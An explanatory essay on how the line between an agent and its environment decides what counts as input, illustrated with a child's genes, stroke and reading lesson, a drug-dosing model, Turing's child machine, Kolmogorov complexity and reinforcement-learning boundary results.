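# What counts as input to an agent: genes, development and injury in the making of a mind

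## What are an agent and an input, and why does the line between them matter?

An agent is a system that selects actions. Its environment is everything outside it, and its input is whatever crosses from the environment into the agent and affects what the agent later does or becomes. People disagree about how to apply these terms when they compare minds. Some hold that a learning machine is only the product of what its makers put into it, while a human being is something more. Others reply that ancestors, parents and teachers put a great deal into a human being too. Whether that reply works depends on what counts as input, which depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins.

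The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, treats human intelligence as a gift and as part of what it means to be created in the image of God. According to Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, the note distinguishes sharply between the two kinds of intelligence, and machines remain human tools. An online summary, also titled *Antiqua et Nova*, says part of the contrast is that human intelligence develops organically as a person grows in body and mind.

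Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to the opposite view when the Indian Express asked him how much energy ChatGPT uses. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Rebuts ChatGPT Energy-Guzzle Claims*, he answered that training a human takes about 20 years and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, interpreted this as equating human and machine intelligence. Dagens' *ChatGPT boss criticized after controversial AI efficiency comments* quotes Sridhar Vembu, a technology executive, who did not want a world in which "we equate a piece of technology to a human being".

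Altman was talking about energy, though, and food doesn't teach a child to spell. His sum is interesting here because it adds a childhood to the whole of human evolution, and it is not obvious that the two belong in the same total.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) uses "input" for the state in which the agent must choose.

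A thermostat does a crude version of this, without the learning. The thermostat is the agent, the room is its environment, and the temperature reading is its input. The sensor is its input channel, the route by which input normally arrives, as eyes and ears are for a person. Suppose somebody hits the thermostat with a hammer. The blow comes from outside and affects what the thermostat does afterwards, so it is input by the definition above. But it did not come through the sensor, and most people would hesitate to say that the thermostat had received any information about the room.

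The initial state of an agent is its condition when the description of it starts, such as the thermostat's condition when it comes out of the box. A parameter is a quantity that determines how the agent responds and that the description holds constant. The dial setting is a parameter if the description covers one night on which nobody touches the dial. If the description covers a winter in a shared house where people keep turning the dial, the setting is an input, because it comes from outside the thermostat. Whether the setting counts as a parameter or an input therefore depends on the description, since the thermostat is built the same way in both cases.

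Learning is a lasting change in an agent that results from its own interactions with its environment, as when a dog comes to expect a walk on hearing the lead rattle. Sutton and Barto distinguish evolution from learning. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes their point that evolutionary methods ignore which states an individual passes through in its lifetime and which actions it selects. These methods keep the better performers and discard the rest. This procedure differs from individual learning, whether or not a species can also learn.

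A trait is innate, roughly, if it develops without learning. A baby can suck at birth without being taught. But presence at birth is a poor test of innateness, because teeth appear months later without learning, while a newborn may already recognise its mother's voice from hearing it in the womb.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one conclusion over others that fit the same data. For example, when an adult points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", the word could mean the ears, the colour or the hopping, but a toddler takes it to mean the animal. The pointing fits all of these meanings, so the preference must have come from the toddler. It could be innate or come from words the toddler learned earlier.

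A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly altering the weights so that the network better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and they usually train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model produces its reply piece by piece from its context, which is the text it receives while running, including instructions and the conversation so far.

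"Input" can therefore mean the training text or the context. How the stages of training compare with the stages of a life is a separate question. Developers supply some input deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a constitution for them, with Claude as its primary audience. It also expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role human text plays in its training. Facts like these support the view that such a machine is the product of what its makers put in.

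### Three events in one child's life

The terms are easier to test on a particular case. A girl inherits from her father a variant of a gene that affects how nerve cells grow. Around the time of her birth, a clot blocks an artery in her brain, and part of the tissue it supplies dies. Doctors call this a perinatal stroke. When she is five, a teacher shows her in a reading lesson that the letters s and h together stand for one sound. Suppose each of these events affects how she reads at ten.

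The lesson is clearly an input. It reached her through her eyes and ears, and if the teacher had taught a different rule, she would have learned that one instead. The gene variant was present in her cells before she had a brain, so it is hard to say what could have received it. Whether the stroke was an input depends on where the line around the agent is drawn. If the line runs along the skin, the clot formed inside her and nothing crossed into her. If it runs around the nerve cells that do the choosing, the artery lies outside, and the loss of blood reached the agent from its environment.

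Sutton and Barto also draw the tighter line. They place a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs in the environment, and they remark that the boundary usually lies closer in than the surface of the body. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from the history of exchanged signals to probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a function from that history to probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the mathematics alone doesn't settle which side to call the mind, and someone has to decide.

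### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, wanted to build a machine that could answer questions well enough to pass for a person. Turing (1950) estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. That comes to about a billion digits, which was also the most storage he thought the task would need. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it.

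To see what this would take, he divided what makes an adult mind into three components:

- the initial state of the mind, "say at birth";
- the education to which other people have subjected it;
- other experience that one would not describe as education.

He hoped that the first component would be small. He supposed that a child's brain is like a notebook from the stationer's, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* had suggested that the infant cortex is an "unorganized machine" that needs suitable education to realise its potential. He had no experiment to support this guess about infants. His scheme does not need the guess to be exactly right, since he also allowed for a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. He noted that such a machine would not have to learn its logic, which in present terms would be innate.

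Turing expected the first child machine to be a poor one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned and try another. Turing compared each part of this search to a part of evolution.

| Building a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to that structure | Mutations |
| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

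He thought the experimenter would be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, while a person who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

In this scheme, heredity corresponds to building the machine, and teaching to what happens to it afterwards. Turing did not call both of them input. He argued that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. With two possible signals, n of them can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty can pick out one item from about a million. Teaching a poem would take far more. A child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca" through yes-or-no guesses, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in a language.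 His limit applies to what passes through a channel during teaching, not to what the builder has already put into the machine's structure.

The division handles two of the child's three events well. The gene variant helps to shape the initial state, and the reading lesson is education. The stroke is harder to place. Perinatal strokes include those in the last months of pregnancy and the first weeks after birth. A stroke a week before birth would belong to the initial state, and one a week after birth would have to be "other experience", though the damage might be much the same and the infant may have experienced nothing in either case. Turing's "say" suggests that he did not think birth was a strict dividing line. He needed a starting point for a building project, and birth is adequate for that purpose.

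Turing himself noticed a second weak point. He remarked that mechanism and writing are "almost synonymous" from the builder's point of view. A programmer enters the child program into a digital computer, so the program is input to the computer but not to the child machine, which does not exist until the program is running.

### Three claims of difference

With these distinctions in hand, the opening dispute breaks into three separate claims about how people differ from learning machines.

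The claim that machines are wholly fixed by their input is false of current language models if "input" means the training text. Two networks that start from different random weights can read the same text and end up with different weights, and changing the design also changes the result. A defender can widen "input" to include the design, the starting weights and every choice the makers made. This makes the claim much more plausible, but the same definition would count the gene variant among the girl's inputs, so it becomes less clear that she differs from a machine. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, so a defender of the wider claim also has to account for chance.

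Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Language models don't fit that assumption if we go by the amount of text, because they train on far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Altman's sum suggests one reply, which is to count evolution as part of the human's input. But then some of it should count for the machine too, because people shaped by evolution wrote the machine's training text.

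Some people hold that machines are not the source of what they do, and that their acts really belong to their makers. The classic statement of this view is Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a wall that falls to a wrecking ball, which is not the source of its falling, with a bird, which does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. The paper argues that this verdict depends on which variables one includes in the causal description, and that the choice of variables is arbitrary. The argument is philosophical, and the paper says that a formal proof is still to come. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong, because several descriptions can be plausible without being equally good, and the paper leaves open how one should choose among them.

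### What caused a mind and what was input to it

People who argue about these claims tend to confuse what caused a mind to be as it is with what was input to it.

A full answer to the first question would be very long. It would include the gene variant, the stroke and the lesson, along with the oxygen the girl breathed, the iodine in her food and a good deal of luck in how her nerve cells connected. We can't answer the second question until we say which system is the agent and when the description of it starts, because input has to be input *to* something.

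What counts as input also depends on when the description starts. If it starts on the morning of the reading lesson, the gene variant and the stroke have already affected the girl's initial state, and only the lesson can be input. If it starts in the middle of the pregnancy, the stroke has not happened yet, and it could count as input if the agent's edge lies inside the artery. If it starts before conception, there is no girl yet for the father's gene to be an input to.

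The claim that genes and upbringing "were put into" human beings too is correct as a statement about causes, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people make themselves from nothing. But it does not by itself show that genes are input to a person in the sense that a lesson is. Someone who says that machines are only the product of their input makes the same mistake about machines, concluding that everything in a machine was delivered to it because its makers caused it to exist.

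*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that agents have no sharp boundaries, and that people single out relatively connected and stable parts of the world as agents because doing so helps them describe what happens. It points out that even in a simple program it can be unclear which lines of code are the agent and which are the environment. If that is right, the question about input has no answer until someone draws a line between the two. The question about causes doesn't depend on that line, because the clot damaged the girl's brain wherever we draw it, and she would have read differently without the clot.

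## Can the same behaviour be described with different inputs?

Moving the line around an agent, or the moment at which its description starts, changes what counts as input. A system small enough to work out by hand shows how far this freedom goes. It has a single state x, which changes from one step to the next by the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the input and a is a parameter. Suppose that x is the number of milligrams of a drug in a patient's blood and that each step lasts an hour. Her kidneys remove half of the drug every hour, so a = 0.5, and u(t) is the dose that reaches her blood during the hour. A bloodstream is not an agent, but the terms "state", "input" and "parameter" apply to it in the same way.

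### An early dose or a different start

One patient has 4 mg of a drug in her blood at noon and takes no more. Her level falls to 2 mg at one o'clock, 1 mg at two and 0.5 mg at three. Another patient has none at noon and gets a 2 mg dose in the first hour. Her level at one o'clock is also 2 mg, and from then on the two patients have the same level. A blood test at three o'clock can't show which of them took the dose.

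In general, a starting amount s has the same effect from one o'clock onwards as a first dose of a·s. A first dose can also be replaced by a starting amount, unless a = 0. In that case the kidneys remove all of the drug within the hour, so no starting amount could have the same effect as a dose.

These two patients have different histories, and a nurse who watched them both would know which one took the dose. But we can also describe a single patient in either way, depending on when her chart starts. The start time doesn't affect her blood, but the first patient's 4 mg are her initial state if the chart starts at noon, and a dose she received before noon if it starts at eleven, when she had none of the drug in her blood.

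For a system like this one, we can separate the effect of the starting state from the effect of the inputs:

x(t) = aᵗ·x(0) + aᵗ⁻¹·u(0) + aᵗ⁻²·u(1) + … + u(t−1).

The first term comes from the initial state, and all the others come from doses. *Zero-Input Response of State Space Models*, a teaching page from Stanford's computer music centre, states the general rule that a linear system's complete response is the sum of a part due to its initial state and a part due to its input. Lecture slides from Imperial College London illustrate the two parts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A charged capacitor discharging through a resistor shows the effect of the initial state alone, while an empty capacitor charging from a voltage source shows the effect of input alone.

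The share of a result attributed to input depends on when the record starts, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a patient has 4 mg of a drug in her blood at noon and receives another 2 mg over the next hour. At three o'clock she has 1 mg left, of which 0.5 mg comes from the original 4 mg and 0.5 mg from the later dose. If her chart starts at noon, input accounts for half of what is left. If it starts at eleven, when she had no drug in her blood, the 4 mg also counts as input, so input accounts for all of it.

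### A difference in the parameter

Suppose damaged kidneys leave 80% of the drug in the blood each hour, so that a = 0.8. Since 0.8·x = 0.5·x + 0.3·x, a patient with healthy kidneys will have the same drug levels as one with damaged kidneys if she receives an extra 0.3·x every hour.

| Time | Healthy kidneys, no dose (mg) | Damaged kidneys, no dose (mg) | Dose in the next hour that makes the healthy patient match (mg) |
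|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| One o'clock | 2 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Two o'clock | 1 | 2.56 | 0.77 |
| Three o'clock | 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.61 |

No single early dose will do this, because the healthy patient's level goes back to halving every hour as soon as the doses stop. The extra doses get smaller but never end, and their total approaches 6 mg.

Somebody could write this list of doses in advance, and it would work for this patient. It would fail for a patient who started with 10 mg, who would need 3 mg in the first hour. The damaged kidneys slow the removal of any amount, including any later dose. To imitate this effect in full, a nurse has to measure the level every hour and give 0.3 times the amount she finds, so the input has to depend on the patient's current state.

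The system has a parameter of 0.5 and a permanent input if we treat the nurse as outside it, but a parameter of 0.8 and no input if we count her as part of it.

The imitation also depends on which inputs are possible. Making the damaged patient match the healthy one would take an input of −0.3·x, which means removing drug from the blood. Pills can't do that, although a dialysis machine might. So if pills are the only input, we can redescribe slow kidneys as healthy kidneys plus input, but not the reverse.

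### A second channel

A third option is to make a part of the state. The system then has two state variables and two rules:

x(t+1) = a(t)·x(t) + u(t)

a(t+1) = a(t).

The drug levels are exactly the same as before, but a, which was a parameter, is now an initial condition, just as the 4 mg at noon was. A dose can still change x, but no dose of any size will ever change a, because u does not appear in the second rule.

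Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, has a term for this. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a state reachable if some sequence of inputs takes the system there from zero. One of their examples has two quantities that keep their values and receive the same input at every step. We can think of them as the knowledge of two pupils who forget nothing and sit through the same lessons, with each lesson adding the same amount to both:

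x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t).

The lessons affect both pupils, but if both start at zero, no sequence of lessons can make one know more than the other.

The general test for a linear system uses its matrix form, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t). For n state variables, one counts the independent columns among B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Every state is reachable only if the count is n, and then n steps are enough. For the two pupils, B and AB are both (1, 1), so the count is one and the lessons can only move both pupils by the same amount. Dahleh and colleagues also show that one can always rewrite an unreachable system so that part of it evolves independently of the input. For the pupils, that part is the difference between them, which never changes. If one pupil ends up ahead, the gap must have been there at the start or come from something other than the lessons.

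When *a* is part of the state, the drug system is nonlinear because it multiplies one state variable by another, so this theorem doesn't cover it. But its second rule has the same undriven form, so we can see directly that the input can't affect *a*.

To change a, we need a second channel, v:

a(t+1) = a(t) + v(t).

If v is 0.3 for one hour and zero afterwards, a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there. This is a rough first model of an injury, in which a single event, separate from the doses, changes how the patient responds to every later dose. Imitating that change through the doses alone would take an input that never stops.

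The sketch does not represent harm, since an operation that repaired the kidneys would use the same channel with v = −0.3. It also keeps the two channels separate, but some real drugs damage the kidneys, so one dose changes both x and a. A lesson can also change both, because a child who learns to read can then learn other things from books. The girl's stroke looks more like an event in v than her reading lesson does, but a brain has many parameters, and the comparison needs evidence from real injuries.

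### Program and data

Programmers can also move the line between a program and its input. For example, a program might take an exchange rate and an amount of money as inputs and multiply them. A shop that always uses today's rate can write the rate into the program, leaving the amount as the only input. The rate is now part of the program, and the customer gets the same answer as before.

The s-m-n theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, generalises this. A mechanical procedure can take any program with several inputs, along with values for some of them, and produce a new program that has those values built in and needs only the remaining inputs. For example, fixing a = 0.5 in a program that calculates a·x + u from three numbers gives a program that needs only x and u.

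Going the other way, a machine's structure can become data. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, consists of a finite list of rules and a tape of symbols. Its input is whatever is on the tape at the start. As Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains, one can write any machine's rules as a string of 0s and 1s and number all the possible machines. A universal machine U reads a pair (i, x) from its tape, reconstructs the rules of machine number i, and then does to x what that machine would have done:

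U(i, x) = Tᵢ(x).

The rules that made up the whole structure of machine i are part of the input to U. Bédard accordingly defines a program as an input of a Turing machine. Not everything can be moved into the input, because U needs rules of its own to read the tape.

Turing's 1936 paper on these machines describes the same exchange in a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper. In a passage that Bédard quotes, Turing argued that complicated states of mind "can be avoided by writing more symbols on the tape". A clerk who adds up a column of figures can remember the digit to carry or write it down, and he gets the same total either way. If we draw the line around the clerk, the digit is an input only when he writes it down and reads it back.

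### How long is the shortest description?

If we can move material so freely between machine and input, it might be better to ask how much description a thing needs in total. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal machine print x. A short program can print a million repetitions of "01", while a string without any pattern needs a program about as long as itself.

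This length depends on the machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how much. Suppose that machine number i prints a string when it receives the program q. Then U can print the same string when it receives i followed by q. It also needs to know where i ends, and in the coding that Bédard uses, an i of n binary digits takes up 2n + 1 bits. That extra cost is the same for every string. Applying the argument in both directions to two universal machines U and V gives

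|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c depends on the two machines but not on x.

The theorem requires machines that can read programs without lengthening them too much, and not every universal machine can. Bédard's counterexample is a machine that accepts a program q only as a row of q ones. A program of 20 bits then becomes a row of more than a million ones, and no constant can bound the added length as programs get longer.

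*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) compares the size of c to the length of a compiler, a program that translates one programming language into another. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but he had no proof of this. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that c can be arbitrarily large in practice, and that the theorem gives no rate at which the estimates of different machines converge.

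Suppose c is 500 bits. For a text whose shortest program has a million bits, changing the machine alters the length by at most 0.05%. But a string with a 40-bit program on one machine might need 540 bits on the other. The theorem guarantees that both machines put two strings in the same order only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, which here is 1,000 bits, so it doesn't settle which of two short strings is simpler.

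*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig a universal machine so that any chosen string is very simple for it. The method adds one exception to an ordinary universal machine, so that a very short program makes it run the long program for the chosen string. The new machine is still universal. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given sequence there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal.

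The girl's reading lesson is short in this sense. The sentence "s and h together stand for one sound" has 36 characters, or 288 bits at the usual eight bits each, which is about the size of the constant Kolmogorov expected. A machine with letters, sounds and English spelling already built in might need only a few bits to add the rule, while one without them would need a much longer program. So the number of bits the lesson contributed depends on what we assume the pupil already had.

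Even with a single machine, there is a choice about what to count first. Write C(y|x) for the length of the shortest program for y when the machine has x to consult. The chain rule for complexity is

C(x, y) = C(x) + C(y|x), up to a small logarithmic error.

If two editions of a long novel differ only in the last page, whichever we describe first takes up nearly all of the total length, and the other adds very little. Reversing the order changes each edition's share of the length but leaves the total about the same. Similarly, when a child's existing knowledge overlaps with what a teacher tells her, we attribute the overlap to whichever we count first.

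### What redescription preserves

The different descriptions of the drug all give the same blood level at each hour. The control theorist Jan Willems made this kind of agreement the starting point of his "behavioural" approach. According to *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021), the reasoning is that many systems don't readily divide into inputs and outputs, so starting with such a division is limiting. In the behavioural approach, according to *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (2019), a model is a law that rules out some outcomes, and the system's behaviour is the set of outcomes the law allows.

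For the drug, an outcome is a complete record of levels and doses, and the model allows every record that obeys the rule. Given a starting level, we can choose the doses freely and calculate the levels from them. We can also choose the levels freely and calculate the doses that would produce them, since u(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5·x(t). On this approach, either could be called the input. But *On a Canonical Distributed Controller in the Behavioral Framework* (2022) notes that in a linear system of differential equations, the number of inputs stays the same however one divides the variables. The drug system likewise has one free series of numbers, whether we choose the doses or the levels.

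"Input" here means only that a variable is free, which is a much weaker idea than the one we started with. For example, a doctor can work out yesterday's doses from yesterday's drug levels, even though the levels did not cause the doses.

So redescription preserves total behaviour, if we take that to mean the levels in the blood. It can change the amount of input, which was zero for the patient with damaged kidneys and approached 6 mg for the healthy patient with matching blood levels. It can also change the amount of learning, because anything a pupil learned before the description starts counts as part of her initial state.

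The nurse example also shows that observations can influence the same actions to different degrees. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as the most information that can flow from its observations to its actions in any of a chosen set of environments. A nurse who reads the doses from a prepared list has zero plasticity, because nothing she observes affects what she gives. A nurse who measures the blood and gives 0.3 of the level has some plasticity if the patient's levels vary by chance. If the levels follow the rule exactly, both nurses have zero plasticity, because the readings could not have been different. A nurse's plasticity therefore depends on which patients we include, even when both nurses give the same doses to the patient in front of them.

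### Is the line arbitrary?

The line between a system and its input is partly arbitrary, since the equations don't determine whether the chart should start at noon or whether the nurse should be left outside the system. But this doesn't make arguments about how much was put into a mind meaningless.

But the second half doesn't follow, because some questions have definite answers once we specify the channel. Doses can change the level of the drug, but in this system they can't change the rate at which the kidneys remove it, whether we treat a as a parameter or an initial condition.

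The system also stays reachable if we count the nurse as part of it. Dahleh and colleagues set an exercise to prove that a reachable linear system stays reachable when part of its input becomes an automatic response to its state, as long as a new input can be added on top. Suppose the nurse keeps giving 0.3·x while a doctor adds a dose w. The level then follows x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t), and the doctor can reach any target d in one hour by choosing w = d − 0.8·x. For low targets w is negative, so the doctor must be able to remove drug as well as add it. If the doctor can only add drug, some targets are out of reach, and this limit also depends on the system and the channel.

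We still have to choose the channel, and we could choose one so wide that any trait could be changed through it. If "input" includes surgery, for example, then input can change the rate at which the kidneys work. But widening the channel changes the question and doesn't show that the earlier answer was wrong. No series of lessons could have put her father's gene variant into the girl's cells, but a lesson could teach her the rule about s and h. Both are true whether we start her story at conception or on the morning of the lesson. Someone who says that a trait was put into a person or a machine should therefore say through which channel, so that the claim can be right or wrong.

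## Where do existing theories draw the edge of an agent?

To identify a channel into an agent, we need some idea of where the agent stops. Engineers, philosophers and biologists have proposed rules for finding this edge, mostly for purposes that have little to do with children. An engineer may want to set up a learning problem, while a biologist may want to define life. Their rules classify the girl's reading lesson in nearly the same way, but they differ on her gene variant and even more on her stroke.

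### What the agent can change at will

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This is why Sutton and Barto put a person's muscles outside the agent. A person can decide to raise her arm, but she can't decide how strong it is or how soon it will tire.

This rule depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. Sutton and Barto point out that we may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. An animal's body presumably computes its rewards, and the animal may know a lot about what brings them, but Sutton and Barto still place this computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. If a pupil could feel the pleasure of reading well whenever she liked, she would have no need to learn to read.

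By this rule, the gene variant, the dead tissue and the teacher are all in the girl's environment, since she can't change any of them at will. But in this framework, only two kinds of signal pass from the environment to the agent, the state and the reward. The lesson reaches the girl as a series of states, which are what she sees and hears, and perhaps some praise as a reward.

Sutton and Barto describe an environment by p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ and reward r given the present state s and action a. Suppose the stroke weakened the girl's right hand. When she tries to write the letter s, it comes out wobbly more often than it would have without the stroke. The stroke has changed p, but she receives no signal of the stroke itself and can discover the change only from the states that follow her actions. The gene variant could affect p in the same way. But if the clot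 killed nerve cells that choose her actions, the framework cannot represent the damage, because it gives the agent only states and rewards, and neither can destroy part of the agent.

The rule also seems to put too much outside the agent. A learning program usually can't change its own learning rule, which determines how far each surprise alters its expectations, so that rule would be part of its environment. The girl can't choose how quickly she forgets things, so her memory would be outside her too. If we keep excluding things this way, only the act of choosing is left, and it is hard to see how that could learn to read.

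Sutton and Barto could reply that they do not use the rule to find the edge of a person. They write that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes, and that in practice it is settled by choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task. An engineer writing a learning rule already knows that it belongs to the agent, so this defence works well in engineering. But nobody wrote the girl's learning rule, so we would need to decide what belongs to her before we could use their rule for the boundary.

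Sutton and Barto also set an exercise on whether the line between agent and environment is a free choice. A driver's actions could be what she does with the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, the twitches of her muscles, or her choices of where to drive. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and leave the answer to the reader.

Where we draw the edge of an agent can reasonably depend on what we want to explain. If a learner driver keeps stalling at traffic lights, we need to look at her feet and the pedals, and knowing her destinations won't help. If she is always late for work, her choice of route may be enough to explain it. What we want to explain therefore limits where we can draw the line, although two places may sometimes explain it equally well.

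One body can also contain several agents. In a complicated robot, a high-level agent's decisions may be part of the states that a lower-level agent faces. Similarly, the girl's decision to read the next line could be one agent's action and an input to another agent that moves her eyes.

Other people are also part of the environment, and they change. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers one agent in a game with others. As long as the others keep to fixed policies, we can average over what they do and treat them as part of the agent's environment without changing the probabilities of its possible histories or its expected reward. For example, if a teacher corrects three out of four of the girl's mistakes, this is the same for the girl as a world in which a mistake leads to a correction with probability 0.75. If the teacher becomes stricter and corrects every mistake,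 the probability rises to 1 and the girl faces a new environment. Malenfant describes this as the boundary moving. It seems more accurate to say that the boundary stayed where it was and something beyond it changed, because the teacher was always outside the girl.

### One program with two boundaries

Moving the line between agent and environment can change a quantity that textbooks treat as well defined. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play Atari video games. Programmers usually shrink the high-resolution game screen before passing it to the program's neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives a small image, or as part of the agent, which then receives the full image. The program runs in exactly the same way on both descriptions.

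Moving the boundary changes the optimal value function, Q\*. Q\*(s, a) is the most reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely states, A and B, and only one action. The reward is always 0 in A and always 1 in B. If the agent can tell the states apart, the correct Q\* is 0 in A and 1 in B. If it ignores the state, rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the correct Q\* is 0.5 in both.

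The learning algorithm behaves the same because it uses only the number its network assigns to each state. If the network gives 0.7 for a small image, shrinking the full image and applying the network also gives 0.7, so every error and correction is the same. But many proofs that such algorithms work assume the network can represent Q\*. A network that always gives both states the same number can represent 0.5 and 0.5 but not 0 and 1, so the assumption holds with one boundary and fails with the other.

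Jiang notes that the value of any fixed policy does not depend on where we place the boundary between agent and environment, but the value of the best policy does. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and a blurred image hides the difference between them. Going left in A or right in B gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. An agent that always goes left averages 0.5 wherever we place the boundary. If the blur belongs to the environment, no agent could do better. If the blur belongs to the agent, the best possible average is 1, twice what this agent gets.

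The same problem comes up when we judge how well the girl reads. Suppose the stroke damaged cells that carry signals from her eyes, so that some letters look alike to her. If those cells are part of her environment, she may be reading as well as anyone could with the signals she gets, but if they are part of her, she is reading less well than the page allows. We might therefore praise her or look for a fault in her for the same reading, depending on where we draw the boundary.

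Jiang also shows that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner if the expert's policy is optimal for a badly chosen boundary. A father who knows a picture book by heart can recite it perfectly while looking out of the window, but his daughter won't learn any letters from watching him.

Jiang shows that one can replace some of the usual assumptions with conditions that hold or fail regardless of where the boundary is drawn, but he doesn't offer a rule for drawing it. He admits that his general test for such conditions is not perfectly rigorous, and he doesn't want researchers to give up the older kind of analysis. His result is a reason to be careful with claims about how close a learner comes to its best, because they need a stated boundary. Claims about what the learner actually does may not need one.

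### Does depending on a choice make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues extend the point from value functions to agency itself. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. A system has agency if

- a boundary separates it from its surroundings;
- it is the source of its own actions;
- it has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the environment;
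- it steers its experience in light of those goals.

They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of the boundary, because we could count the stick as part of the person or not. On the source of action, *Discovering agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding agents in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues say that what the method finds is "relative to a frame", meaning the choice of variables in the model.

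It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. We can say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. We need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

Whether the girl still adapts after her reading lesson depends on what counts as adaptation. She says one word when she sees "ship" and another when she sees "shop". If any change in output counts, she adapts every time she turns the page. If only a change in how she responds to the same letters counts, she adapted during the lesson and has only used the result since.

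Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame, and that the choices in that frame are arbitrary. They have not yet rigorously defined a frame or formally proved their conclusion, but even a proof that agency is relative to a frame would not show that the choices are arbitrary. Whether a train is moving also depends on a frame of reference, but the choice of frame is not arbitrary. Someone who wants to board the train should measure its speed from the platform, while someone pouring coffee in the dining car can ignore that speed. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one description into the other.

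Some frames are also worse than others. If we leave the wrecking ball out of the causal model of the falling wall, for example, the wall seems to fall by itself. We then can't use the model to work out that the wall would have stayed up if the crane driver had gone home, which is a reason to include the ball.

The claim about sources of action is also weaker than the conclusion. It requires only that two plausible choices of variables give opposite verdicts in some cases, and in many others every plausible choice could still give the same verdict. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be selected by how well they predict or explain, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating certain systems as agents is useful. If that works, the choice of frame is not arbitrary. Usefulness does depend on our interests, as a defender could answer, but some frames still serve a given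 interest better than others.

### Influence in both directions

Another approach is to ask how much a system and its surroundings affect each other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* measures this with directed information. For two series X and Y, this is the amount that X so far tells us about the next item in Y, beyond what Y's own past tells us, added up over all the steps:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

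With O for an agent's observations and A for its actions, the two measures are

plasticity = the maximum of I(O → A) over a set of environments,

empowerment = the maximum of I(A → O) over a set of agents.

Suppose a teacher tosses a coin to decide whether to show the girl a card marked "sh" or one marked "th", and the girl says a sound. Before she learns the letters she guesses, so knowing the card doesn't help us predict her answer. Once she can read the letters, each card determines her answer, so ten cards give ten bits of information about her answers.

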